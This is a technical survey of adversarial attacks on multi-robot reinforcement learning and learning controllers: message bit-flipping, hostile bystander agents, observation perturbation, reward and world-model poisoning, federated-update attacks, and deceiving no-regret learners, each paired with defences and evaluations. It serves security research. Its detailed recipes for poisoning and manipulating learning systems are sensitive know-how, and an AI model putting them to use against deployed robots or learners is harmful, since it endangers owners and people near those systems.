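
R = −(1/N) · Σ_j log π_j(a_j | o_j, m_j)

N is the number of robots, and π_j is the probability that the surrogate for robot j gives to action a_j after observation o_j and messages m_j. An action with probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The sum is a rough guide, since an unusual action can be harmless.

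Next, the attacker trains a network to estimate the long-term total of R, and another to decide which bits to flip. If m is the original bit and δ is 1 for "flip" and 0 for "keep", the robot receives

m′ = δ · (1 − m) + (1 − δ) · m

The attacker works offline. It uses the surrogates to predict how the robots would react to each altered message, and a penalty for each flipped bit keeps the number of changes small.

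Wu and colleagues tested the attack on small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. They report that it reduced the team's reward by an average of 201% over three tasks, compared with flipping the same number of bits at random. In simulation, the reduction was 465%. Reductions can exceed 100% because rewards can be negative.

| Task on real robots | Reward, random flips | Reward, learned flips |
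|---|---|---|
| Robots that cannot see the prey catch it by following teammates' messages | −0.18 | −0.71 |
| A listener drives to a coloured goal that only the speaker knows | −0.21 | −0.43 |

The rewards fell by 294% and 105% in these two tasks. In the remaining task, robots with short-range vision hunt together, and random flips left an average reward of 0.02, which is too close to zero for a percentage change to mean much. The paper's summary table also repeats the first task's attack results for this one, apparently by mistake, while the four robots' separate averages come to about −0.78. Each result averages only three episodes, and the baseline is a team already receiving corrupted messages, so the 201% figure does not measure the damage compared with normal operation.

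The robots' behaviour is clearer evidence. The listener drove to the wrong colour, and the robots that could not see the prey moved away from it. In the remaining task, the learned flips made robots ignore prey they could see. Random flips had almost no effect on that task in simulation, however many bits changed, because the robots could also use their own observations.

An attacker who knows the weights can choose targets more carefully. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, calculate how strongly each incoming message affects a robot's choice of action. Their attacker alters the most influential messages, picks the robot most sensitive to them and attacks when that sensitivity passes a threshold. These techniques made attacks more effective in half of the 30 simulated scenarios.

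Wu and colleagues suggest a parity bit as one defence, which records whether the number of 1s in a message is odd or even. It would catch a single flipped bit but miss two. A cryptographic signature is much stronger, because an attacker without the key can't sign an altered message, but a hijacked robot has a valid key and can sign false information. *Safety in Embodied AI* reviews research that found that systems for sharing out tasks among robots lack authentication.

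### Bystanders that take no side

Peng and colleagues designed an attack that needs no access to the team or its messages. The attacker controls only neutral agents, such as other cars on a motorway, that have no part in the victims' task. It doesn't know the victims' weights, observations or rewards and sees only part of the scene, but it does learn the outcome and the victims' condition at the end of each attempt. This is adversarial interaction in the strict sense. A frozen policy can't ignore neutral agents; a car, for example, has to brake for whatever is in front of it.

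The attacker doesn't know the victims' reward, so it can't train on the opposite of it. Instead, the researchers write a weighted list of ways the victims can fail, mainly by suffering damage or being delayed. The attacker has only a partial view and can't measure these failures at every step, so a recurrent network estimates them. The network learns to make its estimates over an attempt add up to a score based on the final result. On a map with eight marines on each side, two attacking agents needed 2 million episodes to learn this way, compared with 18 million with a conventional reward.

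| Victims' task in simulation | Win rate without attack | Win rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft, one large walker against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft, eight marines against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft, ten mixed units against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at an intersection | 72% | 28% |

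Some of this damage may come from plain obstruction. Each driving task had three attacking cars, and the attacker's reward includes delay. If three cars box in a fourth, it will be late however well it drives. A comparison with cars that simply get in the way would show how much of the drop comes from weaknesses in the victims' policies. Even 2 million episodes is far more practice than anyone could get on a real road.

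On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims against the attack raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, the equilibrium-seeking training method of Guo and colleagues, worked better on the one-marine map, where the victim won 82% of games under attack. That rate fell to 38% after the number of attackers changed and they trained again.

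### Choosing whom to attack

Minority influence always uses the same member, but the most important robot in a team can change from moment to moment. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2026), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, describes an attack called AdapAM that chooses a victim at every step. It alters the chosen robot's observations so that the robot itself picks a harmful action, and it never controls a robot's actions once deployed. The researchers suggest that a patch stuck on a camera could alter the observations in this way.

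AdapAM first trains imitations of the frozen team from recorded observations and actions, as the message attack does. A selection network then learns which robot to target and which action would cost the team most. Finally, AdapAM looks for the smallest change to that robot's observation that makes its imitation choose the harmful action, by minimising

‖o − õ‖ + max( max_{a≠ã} Z(a | õ) − Z(ã | õ), 0 )

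where o is the true observation, õ is the altered one, ã is the harmful action, and Z is the score that the imitation gives to each action. The last term drops to zero once ã has the highest score, and from then on only the size of the change matters.

The table gives win rates of teams under attack in four of the eight simulated tasks, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

| Task | No attack | AdapAM | Minority influence, one fixed member | Random changes to every member's observations |
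|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8 marines against 8 | 100% | 0% | 25% | 6% |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | 94% | 28% | 39% | 23% |
| Football, counter-attack | 100% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Football, three against one | 100% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

AdapAM was weaker than the attack on all members only on the two largest StarCraft maps, perhaps because one member matters less in a big team. It was also harder to detect than minority influence. Chen and colleagues tested a detector of abnormal actions using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.71 against AdapAM and from 0.65 to 0.81 against minority influence.

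Teams that had trained against a variety of attackers had almost the same win rates under AdapAM as ordinary teams, at 0% with 8 marines and 29% with 27. However, AdapAM is a demanding attack. It disturbs the sensors of only one robot at a time, but the target keeps changing, so the attacker must be able to reach every robot's sensors.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the help that teammates give each other. The attack disrupts one randomly chosen member for one step, then for the next few steps disrupts the members that respond, for example by moving to guard it. A disrupted member takes the action that is worst for the team's future reward, by the team's own estimate.

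The attacker predicts which members will help by calculating how one learning update after the first strike would change each member's preferences among its actions. It targets those whose preferences change most. Another network predicts the coming steps, and the attacker is most likely to strike when the expected loss over the whole sequence is largest. Two such sequences, each with three follow-up steps, use eight steps of the attacker's budget.

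An outsider could hardly carry out this attack, since it requires access to the team's internal estimates and the ability to override several robots. The attack is more useful to developers as a stress test, although an evader might get a similar effect with an ordinary feint.

Lee and colleagues also built a defence called WALL, which trains the team under wolfpack attacks so that it doesn't depend on particular members for help. They found that earlier robust training, which usually attacked one member at a time, left teams highly vulnerable to these attacks. WALL made teams significantly more robust. Their university, UNIST in South Korea, reports that WALL-trained agents also stayed coordinated despite communication delays and inaccurate sensors.

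### Filtering messages by learned trust

An owner who cannot retrain a team of robots may still be able to check the messages they exchange. In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (2025), Rudzītis and Chiumento added a filter to a trained policy that keeps three simulated drones in a V-shaped formation. The policy had been trained with perfect communication, and they left it unchanged.

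Each drone runs its own copy of the filter, which learned from 100 normal flights what messages usually look like. The filter checks, for example, how much a teammate's data has changed since the last step and whether its reported movement fits its reported speed. It then uses the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a new message is with how isolated its 20 nearest neighbours in the normal data are. The threshold treats the most unusual 5% of the normal data as suspect. When a message fails the check, the drone replaces it with an average of recent data.

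The filter separated good messages from bad ones almost perfectly (F1 score 0.999), but it reduced the average error in the drones' formation by only 6.8%. The improvement was 9.5% for random noise, 6.8% for a constant offset and 3.8% for frozen messages, which keep repeating old data. It also shrank from 8.3% to 6.0% as the share of corrupted messages rose from 10% to 30%. Detecting a false position doesn't tell a drone where its teammate is, and an average of old positions is a poor estimate while the formation is moving.

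*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) separates detection from repair for the same reason. It adds a detector to a trained network of traffic signals that communicate with each other. With 100 signals, 10% of them faulty or hostile, the detector ranked a bad signal as more suspicious than a good one about 98% of the time. This fell to 84% with 25 signals and a different attack. Murimi warns that such scores don't show that a team can recover, which has to be tested separately.

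Drones in a swarm can ignore a hijacked teammate's messages, but they still have to avoid colliding with it. Byzantine fault tolerance methods keep a group of computers working when some of them misbehave. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes RoboRebound, a system that extends these methods to robots, which can also block paths or cause collisions.

Rudzītis and Chiumento tested their filter only in a two-dimensional simulation and only against simple errors, not against an attacker trying to get past it. The filter is fixed, like the policy behind it, so an attacker could practise against both and learn to send false messages that look normal. They suggest letting the filter update its model of normal flight during long missions. This would help it adapt to changing conditions, but an attacker could then gradually shift the model.

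## How a controller that keeps learning can be manipulated

An attacker who gradually shifts a message filter's model of normal flight is poisoning the filter. Any controller that learns in the field can be poisoned in a similar way, because it updates its behaviour from experience that an opponent partly supplies.

### What an opponent can teach

A robot that learns in the field has no designer there to score its actions, so it has to calculate its own reward, for example by adding a point whenever its software registers a capture. An attacker who tampers with the sensors, the logs or the radio link can change that reward.

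*Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) separates attacks that force a particular behaviour from attacks that make the learner do badly. Making the learner do badly is usually harder for an attacker who doesn't know the environment, because the attacker must first find out which behaviour is bad there. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attacker who starts without knowing the rewards, the environment or the learning algorithm. This attacker watches a series of learners and makes small changes to the rewards they observe.

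An opponent can also mislead a learning controller without tampering with its data. If an evader sends a few expendable decoys through exit A and lets the guard catch them, the guard learns to watch the wrong exit, even though its sensors are accurate and its rewards are genuine.

Exploration can crash a drone even without an attacker, and an opponent can make it more dangerous. A guard whose only feedback is whether it caught someone must sometimes cover an exit that seems unpromising, or it will never notice that evaders have started using it. An opponent who keeps changing tactics gives the guard a reason to keep exploring, and can do this near obstacles.

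### Damage that lasts and spreads

When a drone with a fixed policy loses its target, its policy stays the same, but a drone that keeps learning may face the next evader with a worse one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that an attack on a robot's feedback can cause immediate harm and also contaminate later updates, because the system may store the result of the attack as legitimate experience.

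*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake in observation, execution or feedback can persist through updates even without an attacker, when the cause is only incomplete data or a badly chosen objective. An owner whose robot has become worse therefore has to work out whether someone caused this deliberately.

A controller that learns between flights can also be manipulated. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts the outcome of each possible action. A developer trains the model on a large general dataset and later retrains it on records from deployed robots. The attacker changes the outcome in a limited share of those records, but not the situation, action or reward.

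The attacker first searches for a false world model that stays close to the truth but leads the planner to bad choices. It then alters recorded outcomes so that ordinary retraining moves the real model towards the false one. In simulated control tasks, altering a small share of the records caused large drops in performance. The altered records passed the screening methods that the researchers tried, though those methods had not been adapted to this attack. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's weights. It also needed access to the stored records, so the attack requires more than manoeuvring in a shared space.

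Robots that learn together can pass the damage on. In federated reinforcement learning, a server sends the current policy to every robot, each robot practises and calculates a change g to the weights, and the server combines the changes. The robots never share their raw records. With plain averaging over n robots and a step size η, the update is

θ ← θ + (η/n) · Σ g_i

When a fleet averages its robots' updates, one robot can outweigh all the others. If 99 drones report a change of +1 for some weight and a hijacked drone reports −199, the average is −1, and the whole fleet changes that weight in the wrong direction. The median report would still be +1, so one remedy is to replace the average with a median or a similar rule. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) presents an attack that also defeats such rules. Earlier attacks mostly changed the size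 of the combined update as much as possible, whereas this one turns its direction as far as possible from that of the honest update.

Their defence sorts the robots into groups by a scrambled version of their ID numbers, and each group trains its own policy. In operation, the policies vote on each action. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as a motor speed, the system takes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the proposals. A hijacked robot can spoil only its own group's policy. Fang and colleagues prove that the attack can shift a continuous action by only a bounded amount if the number of hijacked robots is less than half the number of groups. In three simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole, the defended system earned about as much reward under attack as plain averaging earned without an attack.

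With 1,000 drones in 10 groups, the guarantee covers at most four hijacked drones, even though each policy learns from only a tenth of the fleet's experience and every drone has to run ten networks. The guarantee also applies only to attacks through compromised drones. An evader that misleads drones in many groups in the same way could spoil many policies without hijacking any. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes attacks that corrupt the environments where some members train, and suggests weighting each member's policy by how well it performs.

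### Learners whose weights stay fixed

A policy can keep learning after its weights are frozen. An in-context learner is a network whose input includes its recent actions and the rewards that followed. It learned during training how to use this history, so its choices improve during deployment. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, attacked one such learner, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. In their basic test it chose among five options 500 times. Each option paid a random reward around its own average, which lay between 0 and 1. The attacker could falsify the rewards in the learner's record according to a contamination model:

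recorded reward = false reward with probability ε, true reward otherwise

The attacker trained to minimize the learner's true reward and was penalized if its changes exceeded a budget. The budget was large, allowing the attacker to shift an option's reward by up to 3.

The researchers measured regret, defined here as the true reward the best option would have given minus the true reward the chosen options gave. A learner that chose at random would have a regret of about 167. The table shows regret at ε = 0.4, meaning that two in five recorded rewards were false.

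| Learner | No attack | Random false rewards | Attacker trained against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learner, undefended | 11.5 | 37.2 | 59.4 |
| In-context learner, defended | 13.0 | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard method | 8.7 | 34.2 | 94.3 |
| Standard method adapted to discard extreme rewards | 15.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |

The attacks hurt the standard methods more than they hurt the undefended in-context learner, even though the standard methods have no neural network to exploit. Any method that relies on its reward record is vulnerable, including one designed to tolerate some false entries.

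The researchers built the defended version by training the learner and its attackers at the same time on 200 practice tasks, with a separate attacker for each. Each attacker learned to lower the true reward, while the learner practised picking the best option from the corrupted record. Someone must supply the right answers during this training. The defence did not help against random false rewards, which suggests that the learner had become good at undoing the kind of falsification it had practised on.

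An adaptive attacker is a stronger kind that also takes the learner's past choices into account. Against it, a learner trained only with simpler attackers had a regret of 88.1, not far below the undefended learner's 97.9. Training with adaptive attackers reduced this regret to 37.1 but raised the regret without any attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

The defence also lowered the learner's score when there was no attack in a small grid world where it had to find the better of two goals. The undefended learner scored 307 without an attack and 144 under one, while the defended learner scored 267 and 242. An owner who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the undefended version.

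None of these tests involved a robot, and the attacker wrote directly into the reward record. An opponent acting only in the physical world would have to fool whatever the robot uses to measure its own success. If the opponent managed this, clearing the reward record would undo the damage.

### When reward poisoning can succeed

An attacker who can change rewards without limit can usually teach a controller any behaviour, but continually changing every reward takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies when an attack can succeed with only limited changes to the rewards. It covers linear Markov decision processes, in which the rewards and the probability of each next state are weighted sums of a fixed set of features of the state and the action.

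The attacker changes the learner's rewards to make it adopt a target policy. A no-regret learner is one whose average result approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. The problem is attackable if, for any no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes as the number of episodes, T, grows, while the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards becomes negligible compared with T.

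The attack requires a false reward that meets three conditions. It must equal the true reward whenever the learner takes the target action, and it must stay within the size limit for problems of this type. In every situation that can arise under the target policy, it must also make the target action better in the long run than every alternative, by at least some margin. A standard optimisation program can calculate the largest margin that satisfies these conditions, ε*. The problem is attackable if and only if ε* is greater than zero.

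The attack requires little tampering because it must leave the target action's reward unchanged. The attacker alters rewards only when the learner tries another action, and a no-regret learner does that less and less often as the alternatives keep looking worse.

Even without a special defence, a robot can be protected from some attacks because the rewards for its actions are tied together. Suppose it chooses among speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and its reward is a straight-line function of speed. An attacker may be able to tilt the line so that 1 or 3 becomes the best choice. No straight line is highest in the middle, so an attacker who makes only limited changes to the rewards cannot make the robot settle on 2.

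The researchers tested the theory on three simulated control tasks, including a two-dimensional running robot that the attacker wanted to run backwards. The tasks aren't linear, so a neural network first learned a linear approximation of each, which varied between training runs. The attack taught the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of cases where the calculation classed the approximation as vulnerable, and failed in 88% to 93% of cases where it classed the approximation as robust.

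A developer could use the test as a warning but should be careful about using it as reassurance, since roughly one attack in ten succeeded where it predicted failure. The robustness also came partly from the learned approximation, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say it may not carry over to the original task. The theorem assumes an attacker who knows the features and can edit rewards directly, as the owner of an untrusted simulator could.

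### Poisoning by behaviour alone

An attacker limited to manoeuvring can't edit rewards, but its behaviour affects which of the victim's actions are rewarded. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who controls the victim's partner while the victim is still learning. This attacker chooses the behaviour that the victim will adapt to, whereas the attacks on humanoids and Go programs searched for a weakness in a finished policy.

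In one example, the victim has a partner that can play a or b. The victim earns 1 if it matches the partner's move and 0 if it doesn't. It can also do nothing and earn r, a number between 0 and 1. The partner normally plays a every time, so the victim learns to play a. The attacker wants the victim to learn to do nothing.

If the partner plays a with probability p, the victim's best attempt at matching earns the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never less than 0.5. Doing nothing can therefore become the best choice only if its reward r is above 0.5 and the partner plays unpredictably. With r = 0.6, the attacker succeeds by playing a about half the time. With r = 0.4, the attacker cannot succeed through behaviour alone, but one who could edit rewards would only have to raise r above 1.

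In general, the attacker looks for the smallest change in the partner's usual behaviour that makes the target policy the victim's best response. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether any change can do this is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. This is weak protection, because particular cases can be easy, and their algorithms found attacks in simulation that needed only small changes to the partner's behaviour. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's training process, as long as the victim adapts to what its partner does.

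If a drone team kept learning, a hijacked member could teach the others to hold back by behaving erratically, and they might keep holding back even after the owner removed it.

### The three exits with a learning guard

The example of the guard drone and the building with three exits shows how much protection a learning controller can have against an opponent who controls what it learns from. The guard now sees which exit each evader used and can change its behaviour after every encounter.

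A guard that can cover one of three exits might always choose the one evaders have used most. An evader who knows this rule and how often each exit has been used can predict the guard's choice and leave by another exit. If every evader does this, the guard never catches anyone. A guard that had stayed at the exit used most overall would have caught at least a third of the evaders.

More careful counting won't help, because an opponent can defeat any learning rule that involves no randomness by calculating each of the rule's choices in advance and acting against it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives the general proof.

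The multiplicative weights method adds the missing randomness. The guard keeps a weight for each exit, starting at 1. Whenever an evader uses an exit, the guard multiplies that exit's weight by a fixed factor, and it covers each exit with a probability proportional to its weight. With a factor of 1.35, one escape through A changes the guard's chances of covering each exit from a third each to 40% for A and 30% for each of the others.

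By a standard result, if the factor suits the number of encounters T, the guard's expected number of catches is at most √(T · ln 3 / 2) below what the best single exit would have caught. The best single exit catches at least T/3. The average share of evaders that escape is therefore at most

2/3 + √(ln 3 / (2T))

This holds for every evader who does not know the random draw for the next encounter, even one who knows the method, the weights and the whole history.

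| Encounters | Factor | Largest possible average escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.55 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.690 |
| 10,000 | 1.03 | 0.674 |

The version Hartline proves has a looser constant and gives 0.88 after 100 encounters. A large factor lets the guard adapt quickly but also makes it easier to manipulate, so the best factor shrinks as the number of encounters grows.

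The fixed guard that covers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 lets 80% of well-informed evaders escape, however long it operates. The limit on the learning guard's escape rate drops below 80% after 31 encounters. A fixed guard that chooses each exit equally often does better still against such evaders, with an escape rate of 66.7% from the first night. Learning helps when evaders are predictable. If 60% of them always use A, the learning guard's catch rate approaches 60%, while that of the guard that chooses exits equally stays at a third.

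Evaders might try to mislead the learning guard by having the first 50 head for exit A and the next 50 for exit C. With a factor of 1.35, about 4 of the first 50 escape. By then A has such a large weight that the guard hardly ever covers C, and about 48 of the next 50 escape. The total of 52 is lower than the 67 who would have escaped by choosing exits at random, so the evaders do mislead the guard but end up worse off.

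### When the two sides count different things

If the first 50 evaders are cheap decoys, the attacker cares only about the 50 real intruders who follow, and 48 of them escape. The guard has still done well by its own measure, because it caught 48 of the 100 evaders and would have caught 50 by always guarding the best single exit.

When the guard catches a decoy, it gains a point but the attacker loses almost nothing, so the contest is no longer zero-sum. In a zero-sum contest, an opponent can gain only what the learner loses, and the guarantee limits that loss. If their interests only partly conflict, the learner can perform as well as guaranteed while the opponent gains far more than it could against a guard that didn't learn.

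Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out how much an opponent can gain in a one-step game repeated T times. If the learner's actions are a₁, a₂, … and the opponent's are x₁, x₂, …, the learner's regret is

max_a Σ_t u(a, x_t) − Σ_t u(a_t, x_t)

where u is the learner's payoff. A no-regret learner is one whose expected regret, divided by T, shrinks to zero.

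Under mild assumptions, an opponent can provably earn almost the Stackelberg value per round from any no-regret learner. The Stackelberg value is the most the opponent could earn per round by announcing a strategy in advance, possibly a random one, and sticking to it while the learner plays its best response.

An attacker can use decoys to mislead a guard that keeps learning which of three exits to cover. For example, in every 100 encounters, the attacker sends 40 decoys through exit A, 30 real intruders through B and 30 through C, in random order. Covering A is the guard's best choice because it stops the most arrivals, decoys included. Any no-regret guard therefore learns to cover A almost all the time, and nearly all 60 real intruders escape. A fixed guard that covers the three exits equally often would stop about 20 of them.

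An opponent can do no better than V on average if the game is zero-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. Ordinary regret compares the learner's results with those of using one action throughout. Swap regret is stricter because it allows a separate replacement for each action, such as covering C on every night when the guard covered B, and B on every night when it covered A. A learner has no swap regret if the average amount it could have gained from any such set of replacements stays close to zero.

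Against other no-regret learners, the opponent can sometimes earn more than V. Deng and colleagues show this for mean-based learners, such as multiplicative weights, which nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is among the highest. In their example, the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff and then the learner's, and δ is a tiny positive amount.

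| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, δ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value for the opponent is 0. Suppose it plays Top for the first half of the game. Left pays the learner slightly more than the other columns, so the learner settles on Left. The opponent then switches to Bottom for the second half. The learner now loses 1 per round on Left, and Left's small lead soon disappears. Middle has become the best reply, but its cumulative payoff is −T/2 after the first half and doesn't get back to 0 until the very end. Right's cumulative payoff has stayed at 0, so the learner plays Right for nearly all of the second half. The opponent earns 2 in each of those rounds, an average of about 1 per round over the whole game.

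The learner has almost no ordinary regret, since no single column would have earned more than about 0 in total. Its swap regret is large, because it would have earned 1 more each time it played Right if it had played Middle instead. A no-swap-regret learner would have moved to Middle. But having no swap regret does not protect against the steady decoys, because the guard is already making its best response to them and V itself is high.

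### Lying about what one wants

Some defenders try to learn what the attacker values and plan accordingly. Stackelberg security games model this, with the defender committing to a random patrol pattern and the attacker watching before striking. Systems based on these games have helped schedule patrols at Los Angeles airport and for the US Coast Guard. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit a defender that learns from the attacker's responses.

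In one example, one guard protects targets A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a success at A and 1 from a success at B. A defender that knows these payoffs covers A three-quarters of the time and B a quarter, which makes the two targets equally attractive to the attacker. The attacker then gains 0.75 on average and the defender loses 0.25.

Now suppose the attacker responds to each patrol pattern as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to split its time equally, and the attacker strikes A for an average gain of 1.5. The defender's loss doubles to 0.5. The attacker behaves consistently, so the defender can't distinguish it from one that really values the targets equally.

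Gan and colleagues prove that in security games the attacker always has an optimal lie that leads the defender to its maximin strategy, the one that minimises its worst-case loss. The defender could have calculated that strategy without learning anything about the attacker, so this lie can't leave it worse off than it could have guaranteed by itself. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) notes that the result doesn't extend to Stackelberg games in general. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that in general games an attacker can still always compute a nearly optimal lie.

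The defender can counter this by not acting directly on what it learns. In the example, if the learned answer is an equal split, the defender can cover B 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker that pretends to value the targets equally must then strike B to stay consistent, and gains only about 0.5, less than if it had been truthful. In randomly generated games, choosing such responses in advance significantly improved the defender's results.

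### Steering an unfamiliar learner

Deng and colleagues assume that the opponent knows the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, removed that assumption and found that no method guarantees the opponent the Stackelberg value against every no-regret learner. For any method, some no-regret learner leaves the opponent short of that value by a fixed amount per round in at least one of two games. The two games differ only in the learner's payoffs, which the opponent can't work out in time.

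The opponent can again steer the learner if it can estimate the payoffs in a small part of the game. The researchers show this for a learner that has two actions and improves its payoff with every update, and for one that uses a common type of update rule with settings the opponent knows. A robot's owner may therefore benefit from keeping the update rule secret. Hiding the objective is less promising, since anyone can guess that a guard drone is rewarded for catching intruders.

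Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, found that a fixed policy can have an advantage against a learner, even without an attacker. If both sides use no-swap-regret methods, then in almost any game where neither can settle on one predictable action, at least one of them would do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy, which is fixed.

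The same work shows that protecting a learner against exploitation can make it easier for an opponent to figure out. In some games, an opponent that starts without knowing the payoffs can find its Stackelberg strategy reasonably quickly by playing against any no-swap-regret learner, the type that limits the opponent's gains. Against a mean-based learner, the opponent needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of actions.

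Regret is harder to interpret in the many-step games that robots play. It compares the learner with the best fixed choice, assuming that the opponent would have made the same moves whatever the learner did. A real evader reacts, so if the guard had always covered A, the evaders would not have kept using A. Nguyen-Tang and Arora's hardness results show how difficult it is to learn against a reactive opponent. That difficulty can hinder an attacker who faces a changing victim, and it applies equally to a robot that learns while its opponent adapts. The three-exit guarantee comes from a game that starts afresh each night, and there is no general equivalent for a pursuit in which each move affects the next.

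### One loss can be too many

All these guarantees concern averages over many rounds, and a destroyed drone has no further rounds. Suppose the learner is now a courier drone that has to leave the building by one of three exits, and a guard destroys it whenever they choose the same exit. With multiplicative weights, its average chance of capture over T attempts is at most 1/3 + √(ln 3 / (2T)). Against a guard that is equally likely to choose each exit, the drone makes three attempts on average, including the one that destroys it. For T = 3, this bound is 0.76, which is worse than the one-third chance per attempt it would face by picking exits at random from the start.

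A fleet can pool its experience and reach 100 attempts sooner, but under the same limit it may lose up to 41 drones in those attempts, compared with 33 if every drone had chosen at random. Pooling also requires the drones to share updates, so a false lesson taught to one could reach all the others.

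## Making a policy harder to exploit before it is frozen

Before release, a developer can train an opponent against a policy, as an attacker would, and then retrain the policy to correct the weaknesses the opponent finds. This protects against attacks the developer has already found. Some pursuit rules instead have a proof that covers every possible evader, but only under strict assumptions.

### Retraining against discovered attacks

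Adversarial retraining begins with victim-play, in which an adversary trains against a fixed copy of the policy. Once the adversary wins, the developer holds it fixed and trains the policy until the policy wins again. Each round trains the policy to beat one particular adversary, so it can replace one weakness with another.

Guo and colleagues show this with matching pennies. Suppose the victim wins when the coins match and shows heads 45% of the time. The adversary does best by always showing heads, which wins 55% of rounds and loses 45%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Retraining against that adversary teaches the victim to show heads every time. The next adversary always shows tails and wins every round. Retraining has raised the victim's exploitability from 0.1 to 1, and further retraining only switches both players between heads and tails.

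This loop was also run for ten rounds on a simple game with continuous choices, You Shall Not Pass, Pong and StarCraft II, and the two policies did not settle in any of them.

Retraining can also weaken ordinary play, as happened when Peng and colleagues retrained a StarCraft team against hostile bystanders. Mixing in ordinary self-play helps the policy keep its earlier skills.

### Three defences for a Go program

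*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of protecting Go programs from the ring attack that had beaten KataGo. Go should be a favourable case for defence because the programs play far better than people, an opponent has few legal moves, and playing safely does not conflict with playing well in a zero-sum game. Novices can also learn to defend against rings.

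The simplest defence was to train on positions the program was known to play badly. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program defended well against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat it. One of them, trained with 6% as much computing as KataGo, used an attack without rings that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives.

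In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and a new ring attack to the training. Another adversary, which builds a larger, oblong ring, still beat the May 2024 network in more than half of their games.

The researchers then ran nine rounds of attack and repair themselves. In each round, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The victim quickly learned to beat that adversary more than 95% of the time when searching with 256 visits per move, and it could usually beat the earlier adversaries too. But a new adversary, which had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, beat the final victim in 81% of games at 512 visits per move. Training this adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim.

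The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this makes it misjudge large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimated that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 search visits per move. It still lost to attacks that use rings, and at 512 visits it lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played it before.

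| Hardened program | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
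| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won almost no games at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had won 97% of games against the unprotected program. However, a drone that issues motor commands 60 or 100 times a second has little time to search ahead, so the results with little search are more relevant to robots. With extremely little search, the hardened versions remained vulnerable even to adversaries they had trained against.

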